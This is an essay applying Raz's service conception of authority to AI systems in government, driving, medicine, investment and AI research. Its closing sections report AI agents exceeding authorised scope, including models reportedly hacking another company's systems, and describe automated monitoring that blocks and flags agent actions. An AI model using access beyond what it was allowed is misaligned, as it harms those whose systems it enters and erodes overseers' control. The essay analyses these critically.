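On Raz's account, the roadside leader's authority ends when the ambulance crew takes over, without anyone having to dismiss her, because the helpers then do no better by following her. The need for the law of the road continues. If that law disappeared, drivers would probably keep left for years out of habit and because they expected each other to, but somebody would still have to decide what happens at a new junction. The farmers also need new instructions every season. So a coordinator's authority should last as long as the task needs someone to go on choosing, and it should cover only that task. For example, an app that organised a town's evacuation during a flood would have no authority over its traffic afterwards.

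Followers may find it hard to leave a coordinator even when they should. Suppose a company offers Rosa the better version of the device, which gives each farmer 5.25 if both use it. If she switches and Karim doesn't, the two devices will choose independently, and her average will fall from 5 to 14/3. Karim faces the same loss if he switches alone. Each of them therefore passes Raz's test every year by staying with the worse device.

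They can escape only by switching together. Sweden did this early on 3 September 1967, when all its traffic moved from the left side of the road to the right. The government could set the date, and drivers believed that everyone else would comply. People who rely on an AI coordinator would need something similar, such as a vote among its users that could replace it for everyone on a fixed day. A contract that expired might leave them worse off, because each would have to guess whether the others meant to renew.

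## Would better outcomes justify handing public decisions to AI?

Sweden's drivers all switched sides of the road on the same morning because they accepted that their government could pick the date. But most government decisions, such as who gets a council flat, who goes to prison and what a shopkeeper owes in tax, have better and worse answers, and governments often make them badly. If an AI system decided such matters better than ministers, judges and civil servants, Raz's conditions seem to imply that people should obey a government that adopted the system's decisions.

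### The case for the better judge

Suppose a city council receives 2,000 applications a year for social housing, which it rents cheaply to people who need it. Its officials get 200 of them wrong, and an AI system would get 80 wrong. Keeping the officials would mean 120 more mistakes a year, some of which would leave a family in a hostel while a family with less need gets a flat. Anyone who prefers the officials should explain to the family in the hostel why it matters so much who decides.

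In *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy* (2003), the philosopher Richard Arneson argued that democracy is legitimate when, and because, it produces better results than any feasible alternative. On his view, nobody has a basic right to power over other people, including the small share that a vote gives, because such power is justified only by what it does for them. If an AI system governed more justly than voters and their representatives, his argument would favour the AI.

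Defenders of democracy sometimes reply that many heads are better than one. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, traces the idea to Aristotle and notes that it works only if each extra voter is more likely to be right than wrong. If 10,001 people vote independently between two policies, the majority will choose the better one about 98% of the time when each voter has a 51% chance of being right, but only about 2% of the time when each has a 49% chance. Rondel quotes the philosopher David Estlund, who thought people could easily do worse than a coin toss if, for example, they shared a racial prejudice.

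Raz's writings suggest two answers to whether a better AI would displace an elected government. In a passage that Rondel quotes, Raz held that legitimate authorities are "more likely to lead to action supported by sound reason than any alternative method". By that standard, an elected government loses its authority once a better system is available, and Rondel complains that this makes democracy look like a temporary consolation prize. The conditions Raz set out in 2006, however, compare a government only with people deciding for themselves. Suppose a citizen wants to pay a fair share towards public services. Deciding alone, she would get the amount right in four years out of ten. She would get it right in seven by following parliament's tax laws, and in nine by following laws that an AI system drafted. Parliament and the AI both meet Raz's conditions, which don't settle which of them she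 should obey when they conflict, although someone who cares only about conforming to reason would presumably choose the AI.

### Three jobs for an AI system

An AI system could do three jobs for the council. It could inform officials by estimating how badly each family needs a home, leaving the decision to them. It could apply rules by giving each family the points the council has set for overcrowding, illness and years on the waiting list, then offering flats to the families with the most points. Or it could make rules by deciding how many years on the list a child's asthma is worth.

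The council can measure accuracy much more easily for the first two jobs. If the system gives a family 40 points and the council's rules give it 55, an auditor can find the mistake. But the council has no similar way to check how many years a child's asthma should be worth. Some answers, such as zero, are clearly wrong, but there may be no single right one, as with Amir's choice between two careers. A claim that the system makes better rules would therefore depend on a view of fairness that many applicants might not share.

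### Does it matter how a government decides?

*Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* (Hershovitz 2003) argues that Raz's normal justification condition judges only the content of an authority's directives, and so misses much of what makes a government legitimate. Patients don't care whether their doctor read the research herself or asked a colleague, as long as the treatment is right. But people do object when a government makes good decisions behind closed doors, or when its elections leave some groups without a voice. Hershovitz thinks they are right to object. Governments shape so much of people's lives that someone shut out of politics has less control over their own life. Nobody is generally a better judge of moral questions than anyone else, so people respect each other by deciding these questions as equals. Justice may require a fair distribution of power as well as wealth.

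Supporters of rule by AI would reject Hershovitz's claim that nobody judges moral questions better than anyone else, since their case depends on a system that does. His other reasons for making decisions together still apply, because people without a say in public decisions lack control over their lives however wise their rulers are. He concludes that "making decisions together can be more important than getting them right", but accepts that this has limits. A fair procedure that kept producing disasters could undermine the values that led people to want it.

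Rondel adds the case of people who have never voted for a winning party. They must think every election they voted in had the wrong result, yet many still accept the government's authority. Rondel thinks this is largely because the procedure is fair. He also argues that Raz can't distinguish a sound decision reached by voting from an identical one that officials reached through very accurate polling.

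An AI system makes the polling example more realistic. Suppose it could predict every election from people's messages and purchases, and the government stopped holding elections because it already knew the results. An instrumentalist could explain most of what is wrong with this by its likely consequences. A government that never faces voters has less reason to serve them, and nobody could check the predictions any more. Even if the government kept serving people well and the predictions stayed accurate, many people would still think voters had lost something. It is hard to tell whether they have noticed a value separate from the consequences or just don't believe that the government and the predictions would stay that good.

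According to the book chapter *Raz's "Service Conception" of Authority*, Raz thought that governments must meet the same conditions as every other authority, so political obligation doesn't rest on any special requirement of membership or fairness. Some people believe that everyone has a duty to obey whoever the majority elects. Rondel quotes Raz's 2006 reply that, if they are right, this simply shows that elected governments meet the conditions of the service conception. Raz also accepted that participation is valuable in itself and may justify putting up with somewhat worse decisions.

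Hershovitz had already rejected this kind of answer. He argued that if the normal justification condition counted people's reasons to follow a particular procedure, it would fit whichever theory of legitimacy turned out to be true, and so would be empty. He also argued that the condition concerns only the matter in hand, so a drug law meets it if the law helps people make better choices about drugs, whoever wrote it. This restriction is hard to defend, since Nadia's losses at the bakery came from overlooking how each handover affected everything else. But he seems right that the broader condition would be empty. To know whether Raz's conditions favour a parliament over a more accurate AI, we would first need to know how much deciding together is worth, which the conditions don't settle.

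This value fits better under the independence condition, which could exempt matters that people should decide together as well as those they should decide alone. The legal scholar Hugo Cyr proposes something similar in his lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*. He suggests that for some decisions, being right matters less than being *ours*, or being made by a responsible moral agent. He adds that no issue is of this kind by nature, and that it depends on how people regard the issue.

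However, a citizen who is outvoted, perhaps as one voter among 30 million, hasn't decided anything for herself. If she has reason to value her vote more than a better result, the reason probably concerns her standing among other citizens, which Raz's condition doesn't mention.

These objections mainly concern the third job. Citizens elect the councillors who set the points but not the officials who add them up, so using a machine for the adding doesn't take away anyone's vote.

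### Estlund's question

Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008) makes the best-known argument against rule by experts. He accepts that some people may know better than others how to govern, but denies that this gives them the right to do it. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks. Because governments force people to comply, he argues, their power must be justified in terms acceptable to every qualified point of view, which means roughly every reasonable one. Reasonable people disagree about what good government is, so they will disagree about who is an expert at it. Whichever experts took charge, some people could reasonably reject their claim to rule.

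Estlund thinks outcomes matter. A coin toss is a fair way to choose between two policies, but nobody would want a parliament to use one. He therefore holds that democratic procedures must tend to do better than chance, as well as being acceptable to all qualified points of view.

A good record weakens Estlund's objection to using an AI system to apply rules. If an independent auditor finds that the council's officials get 200 applications wrong by the council's own rules and the system gets 80 wrong, an applicant who insists that the officials apply the rules better is mistaken. But the applicant can reasonably reject the system's judgment about how many years on the waiting list a child's asthma is worth. So the objection still holds for making rules, but mostly not for applying them.

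Unlike a panel of wise people, an AI system doesn't belong to a social class, but it can still favour one because people choose the examples it learns from and what counts as success. If the council's engineers train it to predict which tenants will pay their rent on time, it will tend to house people who are better off. The engineers' choices are as open to reasonable objection as the choice of a panel would be.

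A drawback of the acceptability requirement is that reasonable objections could block rules that would house more people in need. Arneson could point out that the family in the hostel also has a reasonable objection, that the council is governing them badly. Estlund could answer that a fair vote doesn't subject the family to anyone who claims to be wiser than they are. That difference matters, but whether it justifies leaving the family without a home depends on how much worse the voters' rules are.

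### Equal standing

Some philosophers think the citizen with one vote among 30 million has reason to care about her vote because it gives her the same standing as everyone else. Thomas Christiano argued in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that people disagree about justice and tend to favour principles that suit their own lives. Under these conditions, an equal say is how people can see that their society treats them as equals. Someone who ignores a democratic law they dislike puts their own judgement above their fellow citizens', and Christiano thought this is why such laws bind people who voted against them. Viehoff, who later explained authority by the value of control, argued in 2014 that people who relate as equals don't let one person's greater power settle what they do together. Democratic procedures let a large society follow this principle.

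Neither argument depends on voters being wise, so neither is weaker if an AI judges better than they do. But both apply better to a human ruling class than to a machine. If an AI system governed a country and no citizen had any influence over it, no citizen would rank above any other, just as none would if a lottery made the decisions. Christiano, though, valued an equal say, and people under foreign occupation might be equal to one another yet have no say at all.

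In practice, somebody will probably influence the system. Lazar (2024) argues in *Automatic Authorities* that if the people who design or deploy a system effectively control it, they have power over everyone it affects. If it works too fast and on too large a scale for them to control, the system itself may have that power. So either a few citizens govern the rest through the system, or nobody is in a position to correct it.

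The problem can arise even when a system only informs officials. Courts in many parts of the United States have used COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, notes that before such tools, nobody could influence bail decisions across many jurisdictions except through legislatures and courts. Now the head of the company that sells the program can do so by telling its engineers which definition of fairness to use. A private adviser to one judge has some influence over one court, but an adviser that hundreds of judges rely on has something close to a legislator's power without being elected.

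Lazar thinks that people can restore equality by authorising those who have power over them, typically through democratic processes, as long as they can withdraw the authorisation. Parliaments do this when they give a central bank a target and let it set interest rates, since they can change the law if they don't like the results. A council could similarly let an AI system adjust the points each year to meet a target it had set, such as housing every family with a seriously ill child within six months. This limited form of rule-making seems compatible with the equal-standing objection if councillors can change the target and switch the system off. Letting the system choose the target would be much harder to justify.

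### Being able to see that power is used properly

Authorising a system would do little good if nobody could tell how it was using its power. In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), a lecture on how algorithms govern people's dealings with each other, Lazar argues that people can use algorithms to govern legitimately if they pursue justified ends, follow legitimate procedures and have the authority to do so. Under the publicity requirement in his 2022 paper, reasonably competent members of a political community must be able to determine that those who govern them meet the standards of procedure and authority.

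Lazar illustrates the requirement with a town that decides to appoint 1,000 litter constables. A computer picks them at random, tells each one privately and keeps no record. The next day a constable orders someone to pick up litter they didn't drop. Although the town did vote for the scheme and the computer did pick this constable, Lazar thinks the constable has no authority because nobody can find that out.

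This is stricter than Raz's knowability condition. A published audit might show applicants that the council's AI makes fewer mistakes than its officials, without showing whether it had used evidence it shouldn't have, such as their browsing history. Lazar also wants to know whether a trivial change in the data would have reversed a decision, and whether the engineers chose arbitrarily between equally good systems. Two systems that each get 80 of the 2,000 applications wrong could disagree about as many as 160 families. If the council picked one because it was cheaper to run, that choice may have decided who got a flat.

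According to Lazar, governments owe explanations primarily to the whole community and only secondarily to the person a decision affects. A general account of how the system works may therefore be enough. This is easier to provide than an explanation of every case, but it gives little help to an applicant who wants to know what went wrong with her own. EU law gives individuals a stronger claim to an explanation. In February 2025, in a case about an Austrian credit check, the EU's Court of Justice held that a person subject to an automated decision can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied.

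One of Lazar's arguments for the requirement is weaker than the rest. He compares a community that doesn't know why its officials decide as they do to a person who bases every choice on a horoscope and happens to do well. Such a person seems less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices for good reasons. But the horoscope reader succeeds by luck, and a community that relied on a well-tested system wouldn't. A closer comparison is taking paracetamol without knowing how it works, which few people think makes them less free.

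Publicity matters more for detecting mistakes and abuse. An audit shows how a system did on the cases the auditors examined, by the standard they used, whereas people who can see the rules can object to the standard. The publicity requirement also applies to systems that advise officials, if the officials usually follow the advice. Lazar accepts that a sufficiently important goal can sometimes justify using power without meeting his standards, including publicity. This could happen, for example, when the legitimate authorities are about to do something terrible.

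### A person to bear the weight

Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that an AI system should not make some decisions, even if it is accurate and public, voters have authorised it, and it always reaches the conclusion that human experts would. Her examples include sentencing someone to life in prison and refusing to pay for a life-saving treatment. In her view, the people concerned deserve a decision by somebody who appreciates what it means for their lives, endorses it, and tells them. Having someone to blame for mistakes isn't enough, because a person should bear the weight of correct decisions too. She bases this on Darwall's view that everyone is entitled to respect as a moral agent.

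She also thinks that handing over such decisions harms the people who would have made them. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence may start to doubt the law behind it, whereas an AI system could apply the same law 10,000 times without anyone feeling that doubt. Unlike the democratic objections, this one directly concerns the application of rules.

Susienka goes too far when she says that we learn nothing about any individual case from probability, so a defendant judged by statistics gets a report about people like him. Judges who think that a defendant is unlikely to reoffend are also relying on what they know of other people. Present AI systems can also read a defendant's whole file, including a letter from his mother, so it isn't obvious that a busy judge would pay more attention to what is particular about him. Her argument about who takes responsibility for a decision is more persuasive.

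Even so, a right to a human decision doesn't guarantee that anyone will take the decision seriously. A housing official with four minutes for each file may never think about the family at all. If officials wrongly refuse 10 in every 100 families who qualify and the system wrongly refuses 4, a qualifying family that insists on an official raises its risk of being wrongly left in the hostel from 4% to 10%. Some families would accept that extra risk, but it seems wrong to impose it on the others.

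Susienka allows that an AI decision may be better than a long delay, and she doesn't want to stop people from choosing an AI judge if, for example, courts in their country have a history of bias against people like them. She cites a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some of their legislators with AI, though she takes it as a sign of mistrust that societies should address. She would let public deliberation settle which decisions need a person. For decisions about one person's life or liberty, it seems reasonable to let that person choose between a human and an AI. Anyone who chooses AI should probably be able to appeal to a human, so that people don't have to give up accuracy to get a human hearing. Individual choice doesn't work for rules, because a rule applies to everyone and no one person can choose who makes it.

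### When advice becomes the decision

Using AI only to inform officials may not be enough for a council to avoid most of these objections, as the Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows. According to Cofone, in *Public Institutions Can’t Outsource Their Reasoning*, the Dutch tax authority spent most of the 2010s using a self-learning algorithm to flag possible fraud in claims for childcare benefit. The algorithm gave higher risk scores to some families, including people with dual nationality. Civil servants reviewed the claims it flagged but had no information about why. The authority wrongly accused more than 26,000 families and made many of them repay large sums. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021 and promised at least €30,000 to each parent it had wronged.

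The algorithm was only one cause of the scandal. Dutch law, as officials and judges applied it for years, could require parents to repay a whole year's benefit because of a small mistake, and a parliamentary inquiry blamed ministers, legislators and judges as well as the tax authority. The scandal is therefore poor evidence that people govern more mercifully than machines, but it is better evidence that human reviewers add little when they can't see the reasons for the algorithm's output. Susienka quotes a Council of Europe report by Karen Yeung, which warns that such reviewers may become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for a system they only partly control.

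EU data protection law faces the same difficulty. It gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions that include decisions authorized by a law with suitable safeguards. An agency could try to avoid this rule by having an official sign every decision, but the Court of Justice made that harder in 2023. It held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it in deciding whether to offer a contract. The same reasoning seems to apply when an official nearly always follows a risk score. The EU's AI Act will also require human oversight of many systems that governments use for high-stakes decisions, but those duties don't apply yet.

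Australia's Robodebt scheme crossed a different line, from applying rules to making them. From 2015 to 2019 the government used an automated system to identify people suspected of having been overpaid benefits. The system took a person's income for the year from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$1,500 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. The system would spread their A$19,500 over the whole year and treat them as having earned A$750 in every fortnight, including those when they had earned nothing. It would then calculate that they owed money, and they would have to prove otherwise.

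Parliament had never authorised this way of calculating debts. In 2020 the government agreed to refund about A$720 million, and in 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Lazar points out that explaining how the system reached its decisions revealed that it was applying a rule "it had no business applying". The system did a simple calculation that nobody would now call AI. Its sums were probably correct by the formula, so an audit that checked only whether it followed its instructions would have rated it highly.

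Arneson could reply that both schemes fail his test too, since they produced terrible results. That is true, so the schemes don't show that a fair and accurate system would lack legitimacy. But they do show that a government can believe for years that its system is doing better than it is. The people who suffered from the mistakes noticed them first, and they needed reasons, hearings and courts to prove them. Even someone who cares only about results should therefore want to protect these procedures, at least until there is a more reliable way to learn what the results are.

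Albania appeared to go further than either country. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement and said that it would make government tenders free of corruption. But the post was mostly nominal. The presidential decree on the new cabinet made Rama himself legally responsible for creating and running Diella. Rama said the system would take over tender decisions gradually.

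If Diella chose the winning bids, it would apply rules that people had written, and a good public record of its choices might justify letting it do so. Calling it a minister suggests much more, since ministers propose laws, answer to parliament and can lose their jobs. Diella's independence would also depend on the people who maintain it. By December 2025, prosecutors were pursuing senior officials of the state agency that runs it over alleged tender-rigging.

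## Which decisions pass the test today, and which do not?

Calling an AI system a minister doesn't show that anyone should follow it. Raz's account and his critics' objections suggest six checks, which are easiest to apply in this order:

1. Whose reasons are at stake?
2. Do those people do better if someone follows the AI than they would otherwise?
3. Can the people who would follow it know this?
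4. Would the choice lose its point if someone else made it?
5. What does this handover do when combined with the others that people have made?
6. If the decision gives power over other people, does whoever hands it over have the standing to do so?

The order matters because you can't tell whether an AI does better at a task until you know what counts as doing well, and for whom. An investment plan that suits a pension due in thirty years would be too risky for a house deposit that a couple needs next spring.

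A failed check doesn't always rule out using the AI, because people can rely on it to different degrees. It can advise the person who makes the decision. It can set a default that takes effect unless someone overrides it. Or it can make a binding decision, which nobody may override in the individual case. A binding decision also needs a source for the duty to comply, such as an agreement or an institution with authority of its own.

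Each use of AI needs different evidence. Advice is worth having if people decide better with it than without it, which the AI's accuracy alone doesn't establish. A default is better than a binding decision if people override it at the right times. On a yes-or-no question, overriding helps only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases where people override it. If the AI is right 90% of the time, those must be cases where it is more than five times as likely as usual to be wrong.

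### Driving

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its passengers have reason to avoid injury, and so do pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers, who did not choose to share the road with the system.

The best independent comparison of driverless and human crashes is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Until June 2025, federal rules made companies report even tiny scrapes, which ordinary drivers seldom report. The researchers therefore read the account of each incident and kept only those they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, which they compared with about 900,000 crashes in 222 billion miles that people drove in the same urban areas, excluding freeways.

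| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Serious enough to report | 1.28 | 4.06 |
| With injuries | 0.28 | 1.49 |

Waymo's injury rate is based on only 14 crashes, and in seven others nobody recorded whether anyone was hurt. If all seven had caused injuries, the rate would be 0.42, still 72% below the human rate. Also, 31 of the 64 cars were empty, so there were fewer people to injure, but that can't explain much of the 68% gap in crashes of all kinds. Waymo had no recorded fatal crashes, but this is weak evidence, because average human drivers would have had only about one over the same distance.

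Over 271 million miles up to June 2026, Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers. Both rates are higher than those Teoh and colleagues found, partly because Waymo counts any alleged injury and raises the human figure to allow for unreported crashes. The proportional gap is almost the same, at 82% for Waymo's figures and 81% for theirs. Teoh and colleagues had only three crashes with cyclists, too few to tell whether the cars were better or worse than people at avoiding them. Waymo now reports 9 injury crashes with cyclists and estimates that human drivers would have had 65.

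In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the chief executive of GHSA, an association for road safety in the American states, complained that people expected driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the human record. Raz's condition supports him, because it compares following the AI with the alternative, not with perfection. But the right human comparison differs for passengers and pedestrians. As Teoh and colleagues point out, the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. A sober and careful passenger might drive much better than average, though she would need an injury crash rate less than a fifth of the average to beat Waymo's. For a pedestrian, the average is the right comparison, since pedestrians can't choose who drives towards them.

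People can know all this about Waymo, because the crash reports are public and outsiders have analysed them, although the mileage figures come from the company. They can't know it about Waymo's rivals, which publish little or no mileage. Kirby considers the possibility that Raz requires people to believe that an authority is legitimate. If he does, Waymo's system has no authority over a passenger who distrusts it, but she loses little because she can take another taxi.

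Letting a driverless taxi choose its lane leaves few people with less control over their own lives. The combined effects of many such cars are harder to assess. Teoh and colleagues note that driverless taxis could cancel some of their benefit by adding traffic, and one software fault could affect every car at once.

So in the places where Waymo has a record, a passenger can reasonably let the system's driving decisions be final. The figures exclude supervised driving, so they don't support the same deference to a car that needs a person ready to take the wheel. They also don't justify banning people from driving, because a legislature would have to make that decision and consider more than crashes.

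### Medical diagnosis

The reasons relevant to a diagnosis are the patient's, although a doctor usually acts on them. Few patients want to diagnose themselves for its own sake, so the main question is whether following an AI leads to the correct diagnosis more often.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors written cases and randomly let half of them use GPT-4 alongside their usual reference works. The typical score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the same cases themselves, it scored 92%. On these cases, the doctors would have scored higher by copying those answers than by consulting GPT-4.

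How doctors and AI work together may explain part of this. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Selin Everett and colleagues tested a system that assessed each case, compared its assessment with the doctor's, and pointed out where the two disagreed. Among 70 clinicians, those who used the system averaged 85% when its assessment came first and 82% when theirs did. Those who used ordinary reference works averaged 75%.

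Written cases make diagnosis easier for an AI because somebody has already decided which facts to include. *Superhuman Performance of a Large Language Model on the Reasoning Tasks of a Physician* (Brodeur et al., 2025) used a fairer test, based on the records of 76 real patients at a Boston emergency department. From what staff had written down when the patients arrived, an OpenAI model gave the right diagnosis or one very close to it for 67% of them, compared with 55% and 50% for two senior doctors who read the same records. But the doctors never saw the patients, and a doctor at the bedside may notice something that nobody has recorded.

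The strongest evidence about patients' health comes from breast screening in Sweden. Jessie Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported the final results of a trial of about 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is normal. In the other, an AI system scored each scan for risk, then one radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, and the AI group had no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings, after a clear result, numbered 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be chance, but the results were enough to show that the AI arrangement was not appreciably worse. According to an earlier report on the trial, the arrangement cut radiologists' reading by 44%.

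In the Swedish trial, the AI decided how much human attention each scan got, and a radiologist still read all of them. This default passes the test because the radiologists could call a woman back whatever score the AI gave. The trial tested only one kind of scan and one way of working, so its result gives a patient no reason to accept a chatbot's opinion on a rash.

Treating an AI's diagnosis as binding does not pass the test for now. On written cases, GPT-4 alone scored 92%, while doctors who could consult it scored 76%. This suggests that overriding an AI often makes things worse, but written cases aren't enough to establish that for patients. Hospitals would also need doctors who could still diagnose when the AI was unavailable, and relying on AI may erode that skill. A trial on real patients that compared AI alone with AI plus a doctor could change this verdict for particular conditions.

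### Choosing a treatment

Suppose Victor, 62, learns that he has early prostate cancer that hasn't spread. He has ruled out radiotherapy, so he can either have surgery or wait and have regular tests. There are good figures on both options. Freddie Hamdy and colleagues (2023) followed 1,643 British men for about 15 years after assigning them at random to monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy. About 3% of the men died of prostate cancer, with no clear difference between the groups. The cancer spread in 9.4% of the men on monitoring and 4.7% of those who had surgery. In a companion paper, Jenny Donovan and colleagues (2023) reported that 12 years after treatment, 24% of the surgery group needed pads for urinary leakage, compared with 11% of the monitoring group.

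Surgery spares 4.7 men in 100 from a cancer that spreads and leaves 13 more in 100 needing pads. On these two outcomes alone, it is the better choice for Victor only if he thinks a spreading cancer is more than about 2.8 times as bad as years of leakage (13 ÷ 4.7). Many men would think so, but a man who hates the idea of further operations, or who has another illness that will probably kill him first, might not.

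An AI system could serve Victor well here. It could adjust the percentages for his age and test results, include effects such as impotence, and ask questions that help him work out how much each outcome matters to him. If his answers imply that he should wait but he says he wants surgery, it could point out the conflict. It might then preselect the option that fits his priorities, as long as he can see how it chose that option and can change the selection.

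A binding decision fails the test, and a more accurate AI wouldn't change that. Better predictions would give Victor more accurate percentages, but the figure of 2.8 would still have to be compared with something only he can supply. The risk is also to his own body, so nobody else has a strong enough claim to take the choice from him.

The case is different for an unconscious patient, who can't make the choice. In the most cited review, David Shalowitz and colleagues (2006) found that relatives and others who decide for patients correctly predicted what the patient would want in 68% of cases. If an AI system predicted patients' wishes more accurately than that, doctors would have a reason to start from its prediction, with the family free to correct it.

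### Household investment

Households that invest for themselves often do badly. Brad Barber and Terrance Odean, in *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (2000), studied 66,465 households with accounts at an American broker from 1991 to 1996. The market returned 17.9% a year, the average household earned 16.4%, and those that traded most earned 11.4%. To show the effect of a 1.5-point gap over 20 years, £10,000 grows to about £26,500 at 5% a year but to about £19,900 at 3.5%.

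Christian Fieberg and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, asked 32 AI models for portfolios to suit 64 imaginary investors. The models mostly took account of things like the investor's attitude to risk, and the portfolios would have performed about as well in the past as professionally managed ones. But Philipp Winder and colleagues (2025) found in *Biased Echoes* that chatbots' suggested portfolios were riskier than a broad market index fund, with too much money in the United States, in a few industries and in whatever was popular.

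A household with neither an AI nor any investing skill can get most of the benefit by buying a cheap fund that tracks the whole market and leaving it alone. An AI might still help by persuading people to do this, noticing that they have no emergency savings, or talking them out of selling in a crash. For many households, these modest services would be enough to meet Raz's normal justification condition.

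Picking shares that beat the market does not pass, because a household could hardly ever know that an AI was good at it. Suppose an AI beats the market by one percentage point a year on average, and its yearly lead typically varies by five points either way. After *n* years, the uncertainty about its average lead is 5/√*n* points, so it would take 100 years for the one-point lead to be twice the uncertainty. If the AI were good enough for its advantage to show sooner, other investors would copy it and push up the prices of the shares it recommended. Its tips would then become less useful as more people followed them, whereas a coordinator becomes more useful with more followers.

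The household must decide what the money is for and how much loss it could bear. Then a cheap, diversified fund works well as a default, and many employers' pension schemes already invest this way for members who make no choice. A binding arrangement could pass the test only if people set it up to bind themselves, as when a saver arranges to be unable to sell for five years. One danger of using AI for this is that millions of households might ask the same model what to do in a crash and all sell on the same day.

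### Directing AI research

AI companies increasingly use AI to build the next generation of AI systems. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how far this has gone. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. AI leads or collaborates with people on more than 90% of the work, but does none of it fully autonomously.

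On Anthropic's scale, "leads" means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. People still tell Claude what to do, so the 26% measures how much work they hand over and doesn't show that Claude directs the researchers.

According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI was involved, and a separate Claude model then rated the level of automation. Since both were Claude models, any tendency to overrate or underrate Claude's part could affect the whole index.

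The index also measures how much work Claude does, not whether it does the work better than people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, offers some evidence on that. It reports that AI systems went from reproducing the results of published papers about 20% of the time in 2024 to doing nearly as well as the test could measure fifteen months later. According to gentic.news, the same document found that the best model chose a better next step in a research session than the person did 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. People were still better at choosing which problems matter and at seeing when an approach was a dead end. A researcher might therefore reasonably take Claude's suggestion about the next experiment, but should be slower to let it choose the project.

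Outsiders can't easily check claims like these. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and found its conclusion inadequately supported. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR criticised the survey's sample size and wording, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

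The combined effects are the most worrying. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review now limits how fast the company can work. Suppose writing code and reviewing it each took half of a team's time, and AI made the writing ten times as fast. The job would take 55% as long as before, and review would take up 91% of that time. The obvious next step would be to hand review over to AI too, but people need review to learn whether it was wise to let AI write the code.

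The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Software screened each of their more than one billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them. The low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents rarely try anything dangerous or that the software often misses it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* argues that existing data may not reveal whether human oversight can keep up with AI research. It recommends tracking how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems subvert their instructions.

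AI research also affects people outside the company, so the last check applies. A company has the standing to organise its own staff and computers, but not to decide for everyone else how quickly to build systems that may be hard to control, so it can't give an AI system the authority to decide that either.

### Acting beyond authorised scope

Raz held that an authority binds only within its powers. In *The Morality of Freedom* he argued that a mistaken directive can still be binding, but not if the mistake is about the limits of the authority's own power. An officer's order to guard the wrong bridge may bind a soldier, but an order to marry a particular person would not, even if the match would be good.

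Suppose a company tests a new AI agent before release and finds that it does excellent research but doesn't reliably stay within its authorised scope.

The distinction explains why this fault differs from inaccuracy. If an agent runs a pointless experiment on the computers that a researcher has assigned to it, it has made the kind of mistake the researcher accepted when handing over the task. If it runs an experiment on another team's computers using a password that nobody gave it, it has acted without authorisation, however good the experiment is. Sometimes nobody in the company could have authorised the action. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after its models hacked the systems of Hugging Face, another company. OpenAI had no right to enter those systems, so it could not have authorised its models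 to do so.

Small failure rates also matter more when a company runs many agents. If 30,000 agents each finish one task a day and exceed their scope once in 10,000 tasks, there will be about three breaches a day. Nobody can predict that number from how often the agents succeed at their tasks. OpenAI has said it will regularly publish reports on unauthorised behaviour by its models, and has released six, which should help outsiders judge how often breaches happen.

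For research, advice passes the test. A default also passes if people set the tasks, the agent can't leave its environment, and people check enough of the results to notice when quality falls. Binding direction by an AI fails several checks.

### Nine decisions compared

The table adds four decisions to these five. A pass applies only to systems with evidence like that described above.

| Decision | Advice | Default that people can override | Binding decision | What better AI would change |
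|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, where a system has a record | Passes | Untested if a person must be ready to take the wheel | Passes for people who choose the ride | More places and conditions would pass |
| Medical diagnosis | Passes if doctors do better with it | Passes for uses with good trials, such as breast screening | Fails | Binding could pass for some conditions |
| Choice of treatment | Passes | Passes if it follows the patient's stated priorities | Fails | Nothing, for patients who can decide |
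| Household investment | Passes on costs and spreading risk, fails on picking shares | Passes for a cheap, diversified fund | Fails unless savers bind themselves | Very little |
| Directing AI research | Passes | Passes for tasks that people set and can check | Fails | The default could cover more tasks |
| Choosing a partner | Passes | Fails | Fails | Nothing |
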